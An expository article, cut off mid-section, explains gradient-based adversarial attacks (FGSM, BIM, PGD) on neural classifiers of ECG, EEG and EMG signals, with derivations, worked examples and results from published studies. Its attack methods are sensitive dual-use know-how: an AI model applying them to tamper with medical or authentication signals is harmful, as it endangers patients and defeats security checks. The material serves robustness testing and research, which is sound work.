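# Gradient-based adversarial examples for time-series neural networks and biosignals

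## Biosignals, classifiers and small perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to a neural network's input that makes the network give a wrong answer. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced these perturbations in 2014 for networks that classify images. They also work on biosignals, the electrical signals that electrodes pick up from the body: the electrocardiogram (ECG) of the heart, the electroencephalogram (EEG) of the brain and the electromyogram (EMG) of skeletal muscle. Neural networks classify these signals to find arrhythmias, detect seizures or recognise hand gestures. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019), Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues applied the image methods to time series in general and lowered a network's accuracy on all but one of 85 public datasets.

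Mohammadi and Zarei (2026) give an EEG example in *RobustSeiz*, a framework for auditing seizure detectors. A small network assigned a seizure probability of 0.05 to a stretch of ordinary background EEG. Changing each channel by 5% of its standard deviation, in a direction computed from the network, raised the probability to 0.89, although the original and altered traces overlap almost exactly when plotted.

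### The signal as a table of numbers

A recorder measures the voltage at each electrode, or between pairs of electrodes, at fixed intervals. Each of the signals recorded in parallel, such as an ECG lead or an EEG electrode, is a channel, and a single reading of one channel is a sample. (Machine-learning papers often use "sample" for a whole recording.) The network classifies a stretch of all channels at once, called a window, which EEG researchers also call an epoch or a trial. A window with $C$ channels and $T$ readings per channel is a table $x \in \mathbb{R}^{C \times T}$, where $x_{c,t}$ is the sample in row $c$ and column $t$.

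These tables are large, so an attacker who may change every sample a little has thousands of numbers to adjust. *Estimating critical values from electrocardiogram using a deep ordinal convolutional neural network* builds its classifier on PTB-XL, a public collection of ten-second ECG recordings with 12 leads at 500 readings per second. One window is therefore a 12 × 5,000 table with 60,000 samples. The seizure network in the example above takes four seconds of 18 channels at 128 readings per second, or 9,216 samples.

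ECG, EEG and EMG signals differ in amplitude and frequency. The ECG and EEG amplitudes and frequency ranges below come from Martinek, Ladrova and colleagues (2021), *Advanced Bioelectrical Signal Processing Methods*, and the EMG amplitude comes from *Wireless transmission of biosignals for hyperbaric chamber applications*. The sampling rate must be at least twice the highest frequency of interest. *Wearable technology in stroke rehabilitation* puts the highest frequencies in surface EMG at 400–500 Hz and therefore calls for sampling at 1,000 Hz, while *Surface Electromyography in Dentistry* recommends 2,000 Hz or more. Sampling rates for clinical EEG range from 128 Hz in *Contribution of the EEG in the Diagnostic Workup of Patients* to 512 Hz in *Quantified EEG for the Characterization of Epileptic Seizures versus Periodic Activity*.

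| Signal | Typical amplitude | Bandwidth | Usual sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | 0.01–5 mV | 0.05–250 Hz | 500 Hz for diagnosis |
| EEG (scalp) | 0.005–0.3 mV | 0.1–80 Hz | 128–512 Hz in clinics |
| EMG (surface) | 0.1–5 mV | up to about 500 Hz | 1,000–2,000 Hz |

These ranges are approximate, because healthy people differ widely and the same person's voltages drift even when nothing obvious has changed. Amplitude also varies within a single heartbeat. Martinek and colleagues give about 1 mV for the QRS complex, the sharp spike that accompanies the contraction of the ventricles, and only 0.1–0.2 mV for the P wave that precedes it. A change of 0.05 mV is 5% of the QRS complex and 25–50% of the P wave, and in EEG it could be as large as the signal itself.

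### What the classifier computes

Most of the classifiers in this field are convolutional networks. Their basic part is a filter, a short table of weights $w$ that slides along the window. At each position the network multiplies the weights with the samples underneath and adds up the products:

$$z_t = b + \sum_{c}\sum_{k} w_{c,k}\, x_{c,t+k}.$$

The result is a new signal $z$, which is large wherever the window resembles the filter's pattern. A layer applies many filters in parallel, sets negative results to zero or applies a similar nonlinear function, and passes the new signals to the next layer.

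*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) tests one such network, a small one that classifies beam-loss readings from an accelerator at the particle-physics laboratory CERN. An ECG network may have the same structure. The input is 630 readings of two channels. The first layer turns them into 256 signals, and the second turns those into 160. The network averages each of the 160 signals over time, and a final layer combines the averages into three scores, one per class. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the network picks the class with the highest probability.

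The loss measures how wrong the answer is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $L = -\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the correct class $y$. In Mohammadi and Zarei's example, the correct class is "no seizure". Its probability fell from 0.95 to 0.11, so the loss rose from about 0.05 to about 2.2.

A gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each of a set of numbers changes. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. It keeps the recorded windows fixed and repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss over many labelled windows. An attack uses the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and shifts the samples of the input, which may be a single window, in the direction that raises the loss. Backpropagation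 yields both gradients with similar amounts of computation.

The input gradient has the same shape as the window, with one entry per sample. Its entries are in units of loss per millivolt if the network takes its input in millivolts. For example, if the entry for one reading in one lead is 0.2 per millivolt, raising that reading by 0.01 mV raises the loss by about 0.002. That increase is negligible by itself, but a perturbation can shift all 60,000 samples at once, each in the direction that raises the loss, and the small increases add up. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses only the sign of each entry and moves every sample by the same amount.

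### Adversarial examples and the size of a perturbation

Write $\delta$ for the perturbation, a table of the same shape as $x$. An adversarial example is a window $x + \delta$ that the network misclassifies although $\delta$ is small and the true label has not changed. Authors make "small" exact with a norm, a single number for the size of the whole table, and require that it stay below a limit $\varepsilon$ (epsilon). Two norms are common:

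$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_{c,t} |\delta_{c,t}|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{c,t} \delta_{c,t}^2}.$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one sample. Under an L-infinity limit of epsilon, the perturbed trace can take any value within epsilon of the original at each sample. The L2 norm measures the total size of the change across all samples, so an attacker under an L2 limit can spread the change over many samples or concentrate it in a few. If an attack moves all 60,000 samples of the ECG window by 0.01 mV, the perturbation has an L-infinity norm of 0.01 mV and an L2 norm of 0.01 × √60,000, or about 2.4 mV. A single spike 2.4 mV high, more than twice the height of a QRS complex, has the same L2 norm.

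Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue for L2 in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification*, partly because they find that a step along the gradient raises the loss more than a step of equal L2 size along its signs. For small steps this is true almost by definition, since the gradient is the steepest direction under L2. The signs give the steepest direction under L-infinity, so if the steps had equal L-infinity size, the step along the signs would raise the loss more.

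An adversarial example must keep its true label, but limiting the norm of the perturbation does not guarantee this. Anyone can check that a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but checking an ECG takes a cardiologist. With an epsilon of 0.1 mV, an attack could completely flatten a small P wave. A cardiologist might then be right to change the diagnosis, and the network's new answer would no longer be an error.

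Definitions of a successful attack also differ. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues compare the network's prediction after the perturbation with its prediction before, whereas Gu and colleagues compare it with the true label. The two definitions agree on every window that the network originally classified correctly, but under the second, a window it had already misclassified can count as a success.

### Goals and access

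An untargeted attack tries to cause any wrong answer by finding the $\delta$ within the limit that maximizes the loss for the true class, $L(x+\delta, y)$. A targeted attack tries to cause a particular wrong answer $y^*$ by minimizing $L(x+\delta, y^*)$. Suppose a network sorts ECGs into five diagnostic groups. An attack is untargeted if it only has to get an infarction classified as some other group. Getting it classified as normal is a targeted attack, and usually harder. With two classes, each window has only one wrong answer, so the distinction disappears. Mohammadi and Zarei therefore distinguish attacks by direction, using "increase" for those that provoke false alarms and "decrease" for those that suppress the detection of real seizures.

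One can also choose a wrong label and search for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier output it. *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks* (2025) presents this as equivalent to raising the loss within a fixed limit on perturbation size. The two methods are closely related, but the first gives a distance for each window, while the second shows whether an attack within the limit succeeded.

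Attacks are also divided by what the attacker knows. In their review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021) distinguish three levels. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and all its weights, and can therefore compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither and can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Attackers often use these outputs to train a substitute network and attack that instead, hoping the perturbation also fools the original. Gray-box attacks lie between the two, for instance when the attacker has the training data but not the network.

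### From pictures to curves

The mathematics so far is the same for a photograph and an ECG, but epsilon means different things for the two. A pixel in an ordinary image has a value from 0 to 255 in every colour channel, so a limit of eight levels means the same thing in every image. A biosignal is measured in physical units and has no natural maximum. The recorder imposes a limit, but it is several times the height of any heartbeat. PTB-XL, for example, stores 16-bit numbers in steps of 0.001 mV, which allows values up to about 33 mV in either direction. Channels also differ in how much their readings vary, so Fink and colleagues give each of their two channels its own limit. The leads of an ECG raise the same difficulty. Any value of epsilon for a biosignal therefore needs a stated scale, such as millivolts or a fraction of the channel's standard deviation.

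Small changes are also easier to see in a time series than in a photograph, because people view a series as a line, where a step stands out, while a faint change to a photograph is hidden among thousands of neighbouring pixels. Gu and colleagues compare altering one point of a series to altering a whole row or column of pixels. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues, 2025) shows a perturbed image that looks untouched next to a perturbed series with obvious artefacts. *GENADA* (2026) adds that neighbouring samples depend on one another and that the altered signal has to remain feasible for its application.

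How far this holds for biosignals depends on the signal. Sokerin and colleagues used six benchmark datasets, including food spectra, power consumption and hand movements, in which many of the curves are smooth. EEG is already jagged, which is presumably why Mohammadi and Zarei's traces overlap so well. The display matters too. At the standard clinical setting of 7 µV per millimetre, a step of 0.7 µV moves the EEG trace by a tenth of a millimetre, which hardly anyone would notice. An ECG has flat stretches between the waves, where nothing masks a jagged perturbation of the same relative size.

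### Attackers and worst-case tests

People compute these perturbations for two purposes, and the same experiment can provide good evidence for one but weak evidence for the other.

The first is that someone might actually carry out such an attack. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues mention fraud, in which someone tampers with the records an algorithm uses to decide on reimbursement for medical treatment. EEG may also come to serve as a credential, like a fingerprint, which would give impostors a motive. A real attacker would need a way to get the perturbation into the signal. Most studies add $\delta$ to a stored file and don't say how an attacker would do this. *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks* is an exception, and designs perturbations for injection by radio from one to three metres away. An outsider will also rarely have the classifier's weights. Tapal and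 Bagley (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, object that earlier tests of EEG authentication assumed full access to the classifier. Their own attacks alter stolen EEG recordings without any knowledge of the system, and they found some kinds of authentication much easier to fool than others.

The second reason applies even without an attacker. The people who build a classifier have its weights and can test how small a change to the input is enough to change its prediction. White-box access is normal in this setting, and *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (2026) recommends it as a benchmark for worst-case vulnerability. At CERN, Fink and colleagues worry about sensor noise and beam fluctuations rather than attackers. They want the predicted class to stay the same for every perturbation in a plausible set, and an adversarial example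 is a case where it changes.

A gradient-based search can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist, so a classifier may withstand an attack only because the attack was weak. Mohammadi and Zarei therefore treat their one-step attack as a lower bound on vulnerability. A counterexample also does not show how often ordinary noise would take the same shape, which is presumably almost never for 60,000 samples at once. It does measure the margin, the distance between a recording and the nearest point at which the network's classification changes. That margin can be worth knowing for a seizure detector on a ward, even if no one ever attacks the detector.

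## Computing a perturbation in one gradient step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) builds a perturbation from a single input gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed it for images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, as a faster replacement for the numerical search that had produced the first adversarial examples. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues applied the same formula to time series.

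### Deriving the sign rule

Write $g_{c,t}$ for the entry of the input gradient $\nabla_x L(x,y)$ that belongs to the sample $x_{c,t}$. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss changes almost linearly:

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x,y) + \sum_{c,t} g_{c,t}\,\delta_{c,t}.$$

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible. The per-sample bound requires $|\delta_{c,t}| \le \varepsilon$ for every channel $c$ and time $t$, and because it limits each sample separately, the attacker can maximize each term separately too. Where $g_{c,t}$ is positive, the best choice is to raise the sample by epsilon. Where it is negative, the best choice is to lower the sample by epsilon. Either way the term contributes $\varepsilon|g_{c,t}|$, so the solution and the predicted rise in loss are

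$$\delta_{c,t} = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{c,t}), \qquad L(x+\delta,y) - L(x,y) \approx \varepsilon \sum_{c,t} |g_{c,t}|.$$

If three samples have gradient entries of 0.2, −0.05 and 0.001 per millivolt and epsilon is 0.01 mV, FGSM raises the first and third by 0.01 mV and lowers the second by 0.01 mV. To first order, this increases the loss by 0.01 × (0.2 + 0.05 + 0.001) = 0.00251. The third sample adds almost nothing to this increase, but it moves as far as the first because the bound limits each sample separately, so moving one doesn't reduce how far the others can move. Only a sample with a gradient of exactly zero is left unchanged.

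The rule changes with the norm used to limit the perturbation. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general relation between this norm and the norm of the gradient that determines the damage. Under an L2 limit, the steepest direction is the gradient itself, and the predicted rise is epsilon times the gradient's L2 norm. The third sample in the example would then hardly move.

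Epsilon scales an FGSM perturbation without changing its shape. Someone testing a classifier can therefore compute the gradient once per window and then try any number of epsilons, running one more prediction for each.

### Why many tiny changes add up

The approximation is exact for a linear classifier, which computes a score $s = b + \sum_{c,t} w_{c,t}x_{c,t}$ and picks a class by whether the score is positive. The gradient of the score is the table of weights. Suppose the window has 22 channels and 256 samples per channel, which is two seconds of EEG at 128 samples per second, or 5,632 samples in all. Suppose also that every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, each channel has a standard deviation of 1, and epsilon is 0.05.

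If every sample moves in the direction of its weight's sign, each adds 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 to the score, and together they add 0.28. If each sample's direction is chosen by coin toss, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical total is 0.00005 × √5,632, or about 0.004. The aligned perturbation therefore has about √5,632 ≈ 75 times the effect of the random one. For $n$ samples and weights of average size $m$, the aligned change is $\varepsilon m n$ and the typical random change is $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$.

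Whether a shift of 0.28 is large depends on how much the score varies from one window to the next. If the samples were independent, the score would have a standard deviation of 0.001 × √5,632 = 0.075. Changing every sample by a twentieth of its standard deviation would then move the score by almost four standard deviations. Real EEG samples are correlated, and a trained classifier has weights that follow the patterns in the signal, so its score probably varies more. The shift would then be smaller relative to that variation, but still larger than the shift from a perturbation with random signs.

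Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a logistic regression model, a linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. The pixel changes are large, but a person can still read the digits.

Their larger claim was that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easier. A network that only filters its input and sets negative values to zero is exactly linear within a region around each input, and its slope changes at the region's edges. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located those edges along the line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many regions, and FGSM directions tended to cross more of them than random directions did. This rules out the simplest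 version of the claim, in which the network is linear all the way from the original to the adversarial example. FGSM can still work if the slope changes only a little at each edge, because it only needs most of the gradient's signs to stay right.

### Input size and vulnerability

By the formula $\varepsilon m n$, doubling the number of samples in a window doubles the effect of a perturbation only if the weights stay the same size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that the weights shrink as the input grows. Engineers scale the random initial weights so that the signal neither grows nor fades as it passes through the layers, which gives a unit with $d$ inputs weights of a typical size proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$. The gradient entries shrink at the same rate, but there are $d$ of them, so the sum of their absolute values grows like $d/\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{d}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues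 proved this for fully connected and convolutional networks before training, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged.

To test whether this growth persists after training, they enlarged small colour photographs from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained similar networks on each size. The summed gradient still grew with the square root of the input size, and the networks became easier to fool, although their ordinary accuracy did not change. The growth weakened when they also trained the networks on adversarial examples. It disappeared when that training was strong enough, at about the point where ordinary accuracy began to fall.

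Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, help to explain why the effect can disappear. They too enlarged images by copying pixels, using handwritten digits, and networks trained in the ordinary way were again more vulnerable at larger sizes. But they proved that the best robustness any classifier could achieve, measured per pixel, is the same at every size. It gets no worse because a classifier can average each block of copied pixels and proceed as if the image were small. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with colour photographs of 3,072 values, and found the photographs far easier to attack, which they attributed to the images' greater complexity.

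Those experiments added pixels without adding detail. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank high-resolution photographs to between 64 and 400 pixels a side. Across 192 trained networks, attacks generally needed smaller changes at higher resolution. For one of the most robust networks, trained on adversarial examples of seed photographs, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images fell from 0.00024 to 0.00004. The typical change per pixel thus shrank by a factor of about 2.4, whereas the square-root rule predicts 6.25. They leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of large inputs or the design of the networks.

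Raising a biosignal's sampling rate far above what the signal needs resembles copying the pixels of an image. If the square-root rule carried over, recording the same EEG at 512 instead of 128 readings per second would double the rise in loss that FGSM can cause at a given epsilon. It may not carry over, because many time-series networks average their internal signals over time, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that averaging layers dampen the gradient. Their theorem also leaves out residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. The network that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked is residual and averages over time. Still, they found that networks trained on short series were harder to fool. The dataset with the shortest series, at 24 readings each, was the second most resistant of the 85 they tested. But three of the six most resistant datasets were computer-generated,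 so the resistant datasets differed from the rest in more than length.

### The first test on EEG classifiers

In *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, Zhang and Wu (2019) applied FGSM to brain-computer interfaces, systems that turn EEG into commands for a machine such as a wheelchair. They assumed an attacker who inserts a "jamming module" between the preprocessing and the classifier, so epsilon applies to the filtered and rescaled signal that the network receives.

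They used three datasets:

- P300, from eight people who watched six images flash in random order. The network decides from one second of 32-channel EEG whether the latest flash showed the target image, which evokes a characteristic brain response called the P300.
- ERN, from 16 people. The network looks for error-related negativity, a response to feedback about an error, in 1.3 seconds of 56-channel EEG.
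- Motor imagery, from nine people who imagined moving the left hand, the right hand, the feet or the tongue, with 22 channels and four classes.

On each dataset they trained three convolutional networks: EEGNet, which has only about 1,000 weights, the larger DeepCNN, and the simpler ShallowCNN.

FGSM needs the correct label, which someone intercepting live EEG does not have. Zhang and Wu replaced it with the network's own prediction $f(x)$ and called the result unsupervised FGSM, or UFGSM:

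$$\delta_{c,t} = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L(x, f(x))}{\partial x_{c,t}}\right).$$

As a control, they added random noise that moved each sample up or down by epsilon with equal probability. The noise and the perturbation had almost the same power. On P300, the signal-to-noise ratio was 20.4 dB for the noise and 20.4 to 20.5 dB for the perturbations, so the signal had about a hundred times the power of either. The perturbations were very slightly weaker for some networks, presumably because a few samples had a gradient of exactly zero.

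The table gives the percentage of windows that each network classified correctly when its training and test windows came from the same people. Zhang and Wu set epsilon to 0.1 for P300 and ERN, and to 0.05 for motor imagery because the motor imagery networks were more sensitive to noise.

| Dataset | Network | Clean | Random noise | UFGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | EEGNet | 81.7 | 81.6 | 19.5 |
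| P300 | DeepCNN | 83.7 | 83.5 | 20.5 |
| P300 | ShallowCNN | 82.4 | 82.6 | 18.7 |
| ERN | EEGNet | 77.0 | 76.9 | 23.5 |
| ERN | DeepCNN | 72.2 | 72.3 | 35.4 |
| ERN | ShallowCNN | 70.8 | 70.7 | 31.6 |
| Motor imagery | EEGNet | 67.1 | 65.5 | 15.6 |
| Motor imagery | DeepCNN | 53.2 | 52.5 | 25.9 |
| Motor imagery | ShallowCNN | 75.2 | 72.1 | 17.1 |

Random noise lowered accuracy by at most about three percentage points, while the computed perturbation lowered it sharply for all nine classifiers. Raw accuracy can mislead on the P300 data, because only about one flash in six shows the target and a network that always answered "no" would score about 83%. Zhang and Wu therefore also averaged the accuracies on the two classes. By that measure EEGNet scored 79% on clean windows, 79% under noise and 22% under attack, so the result does not depend on the class imbalance.

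Accuracy stopped near 20% instead of falling to zero because UFGSM pushes each window away from whatever the network predicted. With two classes, this corrects wrong predictions as well as spoiling correct ones. Reversing every prediction would have taken EEGNet from 81.7% accuracy to 18.3%, close to the 19.5% observed. The match is even closer where Zhang and Wu tested networks on people whose EEG was not used in training. On ERN, DeepCNN went from 67.19% to 32.81% and ShallowCNN from 67.54% to 32.46%. Each pair adds up to exactly 100%, as it would if the attack had changed every prediction. If the formula had used the true label, wrong predictions would have stayed wrong and accuracy could have approached zero. The drop in accuracy therefore understates the perturbation's effect, especially for networks that were poor to begin with.

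Reducing noise in the EEG did not protect EEGNet from the attack. P300 interfaces can average the EEG from several flashes of one image so that unrelated brain activity cancels out. When Zhang and Wu averaged ten flashes, EEGNet's accuracy rose to 95.7%, but a perturbation computed on the averaged windows cut it to 4.3%.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found another reason to use the predicted label when they trained an image classifier on FGSM examples. The trained network was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. An FGSM perturbation is a simple function of the label used to compute it, and the network had apparently learned to infer the correct label from the perturbation. They called this label leaking and recommended using the predicted label to compute perturbations for testing. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More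 Secure* uses the true label in its attack and reports a similar result. DeepConvNet classifies 47.7% of clean EEG windows correctly but 99.4% of those attacked with an epsilon of 0.1, presumably after training on attacked windows. Label leaking is one plausible cause of the higher accuracy under attack.

FGSM is still a common test for EEG classifiers. *SAFE* (2026) presents a method for training a shared classifier while keeping each person's EEG private. It tests the classifier with FGSM and stronger attacks, setting epsilon to 1%, 3% and 5% of the signal's standard deviation.

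### Aiming at a chosen class

To make the network output a particular class $y^*$, the attacker lowers the loss for that class, so the sign in front of epsilon changes:

$$\delta_{c,t} = -\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L(x, y^*)}{\partial x_{c,t}}\right).$$

With two classes, where there is only one wrong answer to aim at, this gives the same perturbation as before. With more classes the perturbations differ. Let $z_k$ be the network's score for class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss gives

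$$\nabla_x L(x,y) = \sum_{k \ne y} p_k\,(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y).$$

In untargeted FGSM, the gradient pushes the window towards each wrong class in proportion to that class's current probability. If a motor-imagery network gives the left hand 70%, the right hand 25%, and the feet and tongue very little, the step will mostly push towards the right hand. An attacker who wants the network to answer "tongue" needs the targeted formula, and even then one step may lower the left hand's probability but leave the right hand as the most likely class.

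Kurakin and colleagues often aimed at the class that the network considered least likely, which is almost certainly wrong even when the attacker does not know the right class. But they counted any misclassification as a success, so their results do not show how often one step reaches the intended class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used many small steps on images and measured how much harder it is to reach a chosen class than to cause any misclassification. The difference was modest and shrank as resolution increased.

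### When the loss curves within the bound

FGSM measures the slope of the loss once, at the original window, and then moves every sample to its limit. If the slope changes along the way, the linear estimate of the change in loss is wrong. Suppose that raising one sample by $u$ changes the loss by $u - 20u^2$. The slope at $u = 0$ is 1, so with an epsilon of 0.1 the linear estimate is a rise of 0.1. But the loss peaks at $u = 0.025$, where it has risen by only 0.0125, and by $u = 0.1$ it is 0.1 lower than at the start. The linear part of the change grows in proportion to epsilon and the curved part in proportion to its square, so the estimate gets worse as epsilon grows.

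A one-step attack can become weaker as epsilon grows. In the image experiments of Kurakin and colleagues, their ordinary network classified 78.4% of clean photographs correctly. One step towards the least likely class cut that to 30.8% with an epsilon of 2 brightness levels out of 255, and to 27.2% with 4. Accuracy was still 27.2% with 8 levels, but rose to 29.5% with 16. An ideal attack would never do worse with a larger epsilon, because a larger bound allows every perturbation that a smaller one does.

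In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that a single step with an epsilon of 16 pixel levels reached, on average, only 19% of the loss that a repeated attack found within the same bound. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the linear term explained most of their networks' vulnerability, but they used an epsilon of 0.5% of the pixel range, about a twelfth as large. Both findings can hold if the loss is nearly linear close to the input and curves further out.

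In networks trained on one-step adversarial examples, the loss bends much closer to the input. Training favors networks on which the one-step attack fails, and the attack fails if the loss curves sharply around each training image, even when damaging perturbations exist nearby. In the network that Tramèr and colleagues examined, the single step reached only 7% of the loss found by the repeated attack. The step failed because the gradient pointed in the wrong direction, not because the surface was flat, since the gradient was larger than in the ordinary network. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked the change during training. Early on, FGSM raised the loss about as much as a repeated attack did, but it fell far behind as sharp curvature appeared.

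Tramèr and colleagues found a way to expose this with little computation. They took a step of size half epsilon with random signs, computed the gradient at the new point, and used the other half of epsilon for a step along the signs of that gradient. The error rate of the network trained on one-step examples rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. An ordinary network's error rate also rose, from 69.6% to 80.0%, although half the allowed change was now random.

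Zhang and Wu's EEG networks were trained ordinarily, and on P300 a single step already reversed nearly every prediction, so curvature cannot have mattered much there. It may have mattered for DeepCNN on ERN, which kept 35.4% accuracy when reversing every prediction would have left 27.8%. Either no perturbation within the bound could have reversed the remaining predictions, or the step went in the wrong direction. To tell which, a tester has to recompute the gradient along the way.

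## Repeating small steps inside the bound

The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small gradient-sign steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so it can follow a loss surface that bends. Kurakin and colleagues introduced it for images. Ismail Fawaz (2020), in *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification*, writes it for time series as a short loop. With a step size $\alpha$ and $K$ steps, the attacker does the following:

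1. Start from the original window: $x^{(0)} = x$.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current window: $g = \nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)$.
3. Move every sample by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss: $x' = x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$.
4. Clip every sample to within epsilon of its original value: $x^{(k+1)} = \min\{x+\varepsilon,\ \max\{x-\varepsilon,\ x'\}\}$.
5. Go back to line 2 until $K$ steps are done.

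Line 4 always refers to the original window, not the previous step, so the total change cannot exceed epsilon however long the loop runs.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes only line 1. It adds a random number between −epsilon and epsilon to every sample before the first step (*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, 2026). "Projected" refers to line 4, since projecting a point means moving it to the nearest allowed point. Under the per-sample bound, this is the same as clipping. CleverHans, a widely used library of attacks, lets users turn the random start on or off (*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, 2016). Some papers call BIM "iterative FGSM".

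### Three steps with numbers

Take a window of two channels with two readings each, an epsilon of 0.05 mV and steps of 0.02 mV. Suppose that a perturbation changes the loss by

$$\Delta L = 2\delta_{1,1} - \delta_{1,2} + \delta_{2,1} - 20\,\delta_{2,1}^2 + \delta_{2,2} - 40\,\delta_{1,1}\delta_{2,2}.$$

The squared term makes the slope for $x_{2,1}$ depend on how far that sample has moved. The last term links the two channels, so the further $x_{1,1}$ rises, the less raising $x_{2,2}$ increases the loss. The gradient entries are $2-40\delta_{2,2}$, $-1$, $1-40\delta_{2,1}$ and $1-40\delta_{1,1}$. BIM then proceeds as follows, with readings in millivolts and gradients in loss per millivolt.

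| Sample | Original | Gradient 1 | Change after step 1 | Gradient 2 | Change after step 2 | Gradient 3 | Change after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_{1,1}$ | 0.30 | 2 | +0.02 | 1.2 | +0.04 | 0.4 | +0.05 (clipped) |
| $x_{1,2}$ | 0.80 | −1 | −0.02 | −1 | −0.04 | −1 | −0.05 (clipped) |
| $x_{2,1}$ | −0.10 | 1 | +0.02 | 0.2 | +0.04 | −0.6 | +0.02 |
| $x_{2,2}$ | 0.20 | 1 | +0.02 | 0.2 | +0.04 | −0.6 | +0.02 |

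The loss has risen by 0.076 after one step, 0.104 after two and 0.142 after three. FGSM would have moved all four samples by 0.05 mV at once and raised the loss by only 0.10, although its linear estimate of the increase is 0.25.

Three steps are not enough to reach the highest rise possible within the bound, 0.2125, but four more bring it to 0.212. During those four steps, $x_{2,2}$ moves to −0.05 mV, opposite to the direction the first gradient indicated. Meanwhile, $x_{2,1}$ alternates between +0.02 and +0.04 because its best value, +0.025, lies between them. With smaller steps, it would settle closer to that value.

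A sample can end up inside the bound either because its best value lies there or because the loop stopped while the sample was still moving. If an attacker takes ten steps of a tenth of epsilon from the original window and no gradient is exactly zero, each sample ends on one of eleven levels from −epsilon to +epsilon, whereas FGSM uses only the two extremes.

### Steps, starts and restarts

The step size $\alpha$ has to suit the number of steps $K$. A sample that starts at its original value can reach its limit only if $K\alpha$ is at least $\varepsilon$. If $\alpha = \varepsilon/K$ and no gradient entry ever changes sign, the result is exactly the FGSM perturbation. After a random start, $K\alpha$ must be at least $2\varepsilon$ to guarantee that a sample can reach either limit, since it may start at one and have to move to the other.

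A random start helps when the original window is a poor place to compute a gradient, for example because training has made the loss curve sharply there. The attacker can also repeat the loop from several random starts and keep the perturbation with the highest loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, did this up to 100,000 times for a single image. In each run the loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final losses clustered tightly, but the runs ended about as far apart as random points within the bound. Some of the perturbations pointed, on balance, against the gradient at the original image, as $x_{2,2}$ does above. From the clustering of the losses, they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses than PGD.

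That holds for the typical loss, but restarts can still lower accuracy. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports an image classifier with 57.4% accuracy under a standard PGD attack. Lengthening the attack to 100 steps lowered this only to 57.2%. With 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, accuracy on a subset of 1,000 images was 52.9%. When an image is close to the boundary between two classes, the attack succeeds if just one of the 1,000 runs crosses it. But this takes 100,000 gradient computations per image, against one for FGSM, and few testers run that many.

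### The founding experiment on time series

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues knew of only one earlier published attack on a time-series classifier, which targeted a nearest-neighbour method on one simulated dataset. They trained a residual network with nine convolutional layers on each of 85 datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of single-channel series. They then ran FGSM and BIM on the test series with an epsilon of 0.1, which they chose by analogy with the image papers.

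FGSM lowered accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test comparing the two attacks dataset by dataset gave a p-value below $10^{-15}$. At least one attack lowered accuracy on every dataset except the smallest, where the network had classified only 30% of the series correctly before the attacks.

The size of the gap between the attacks varied:

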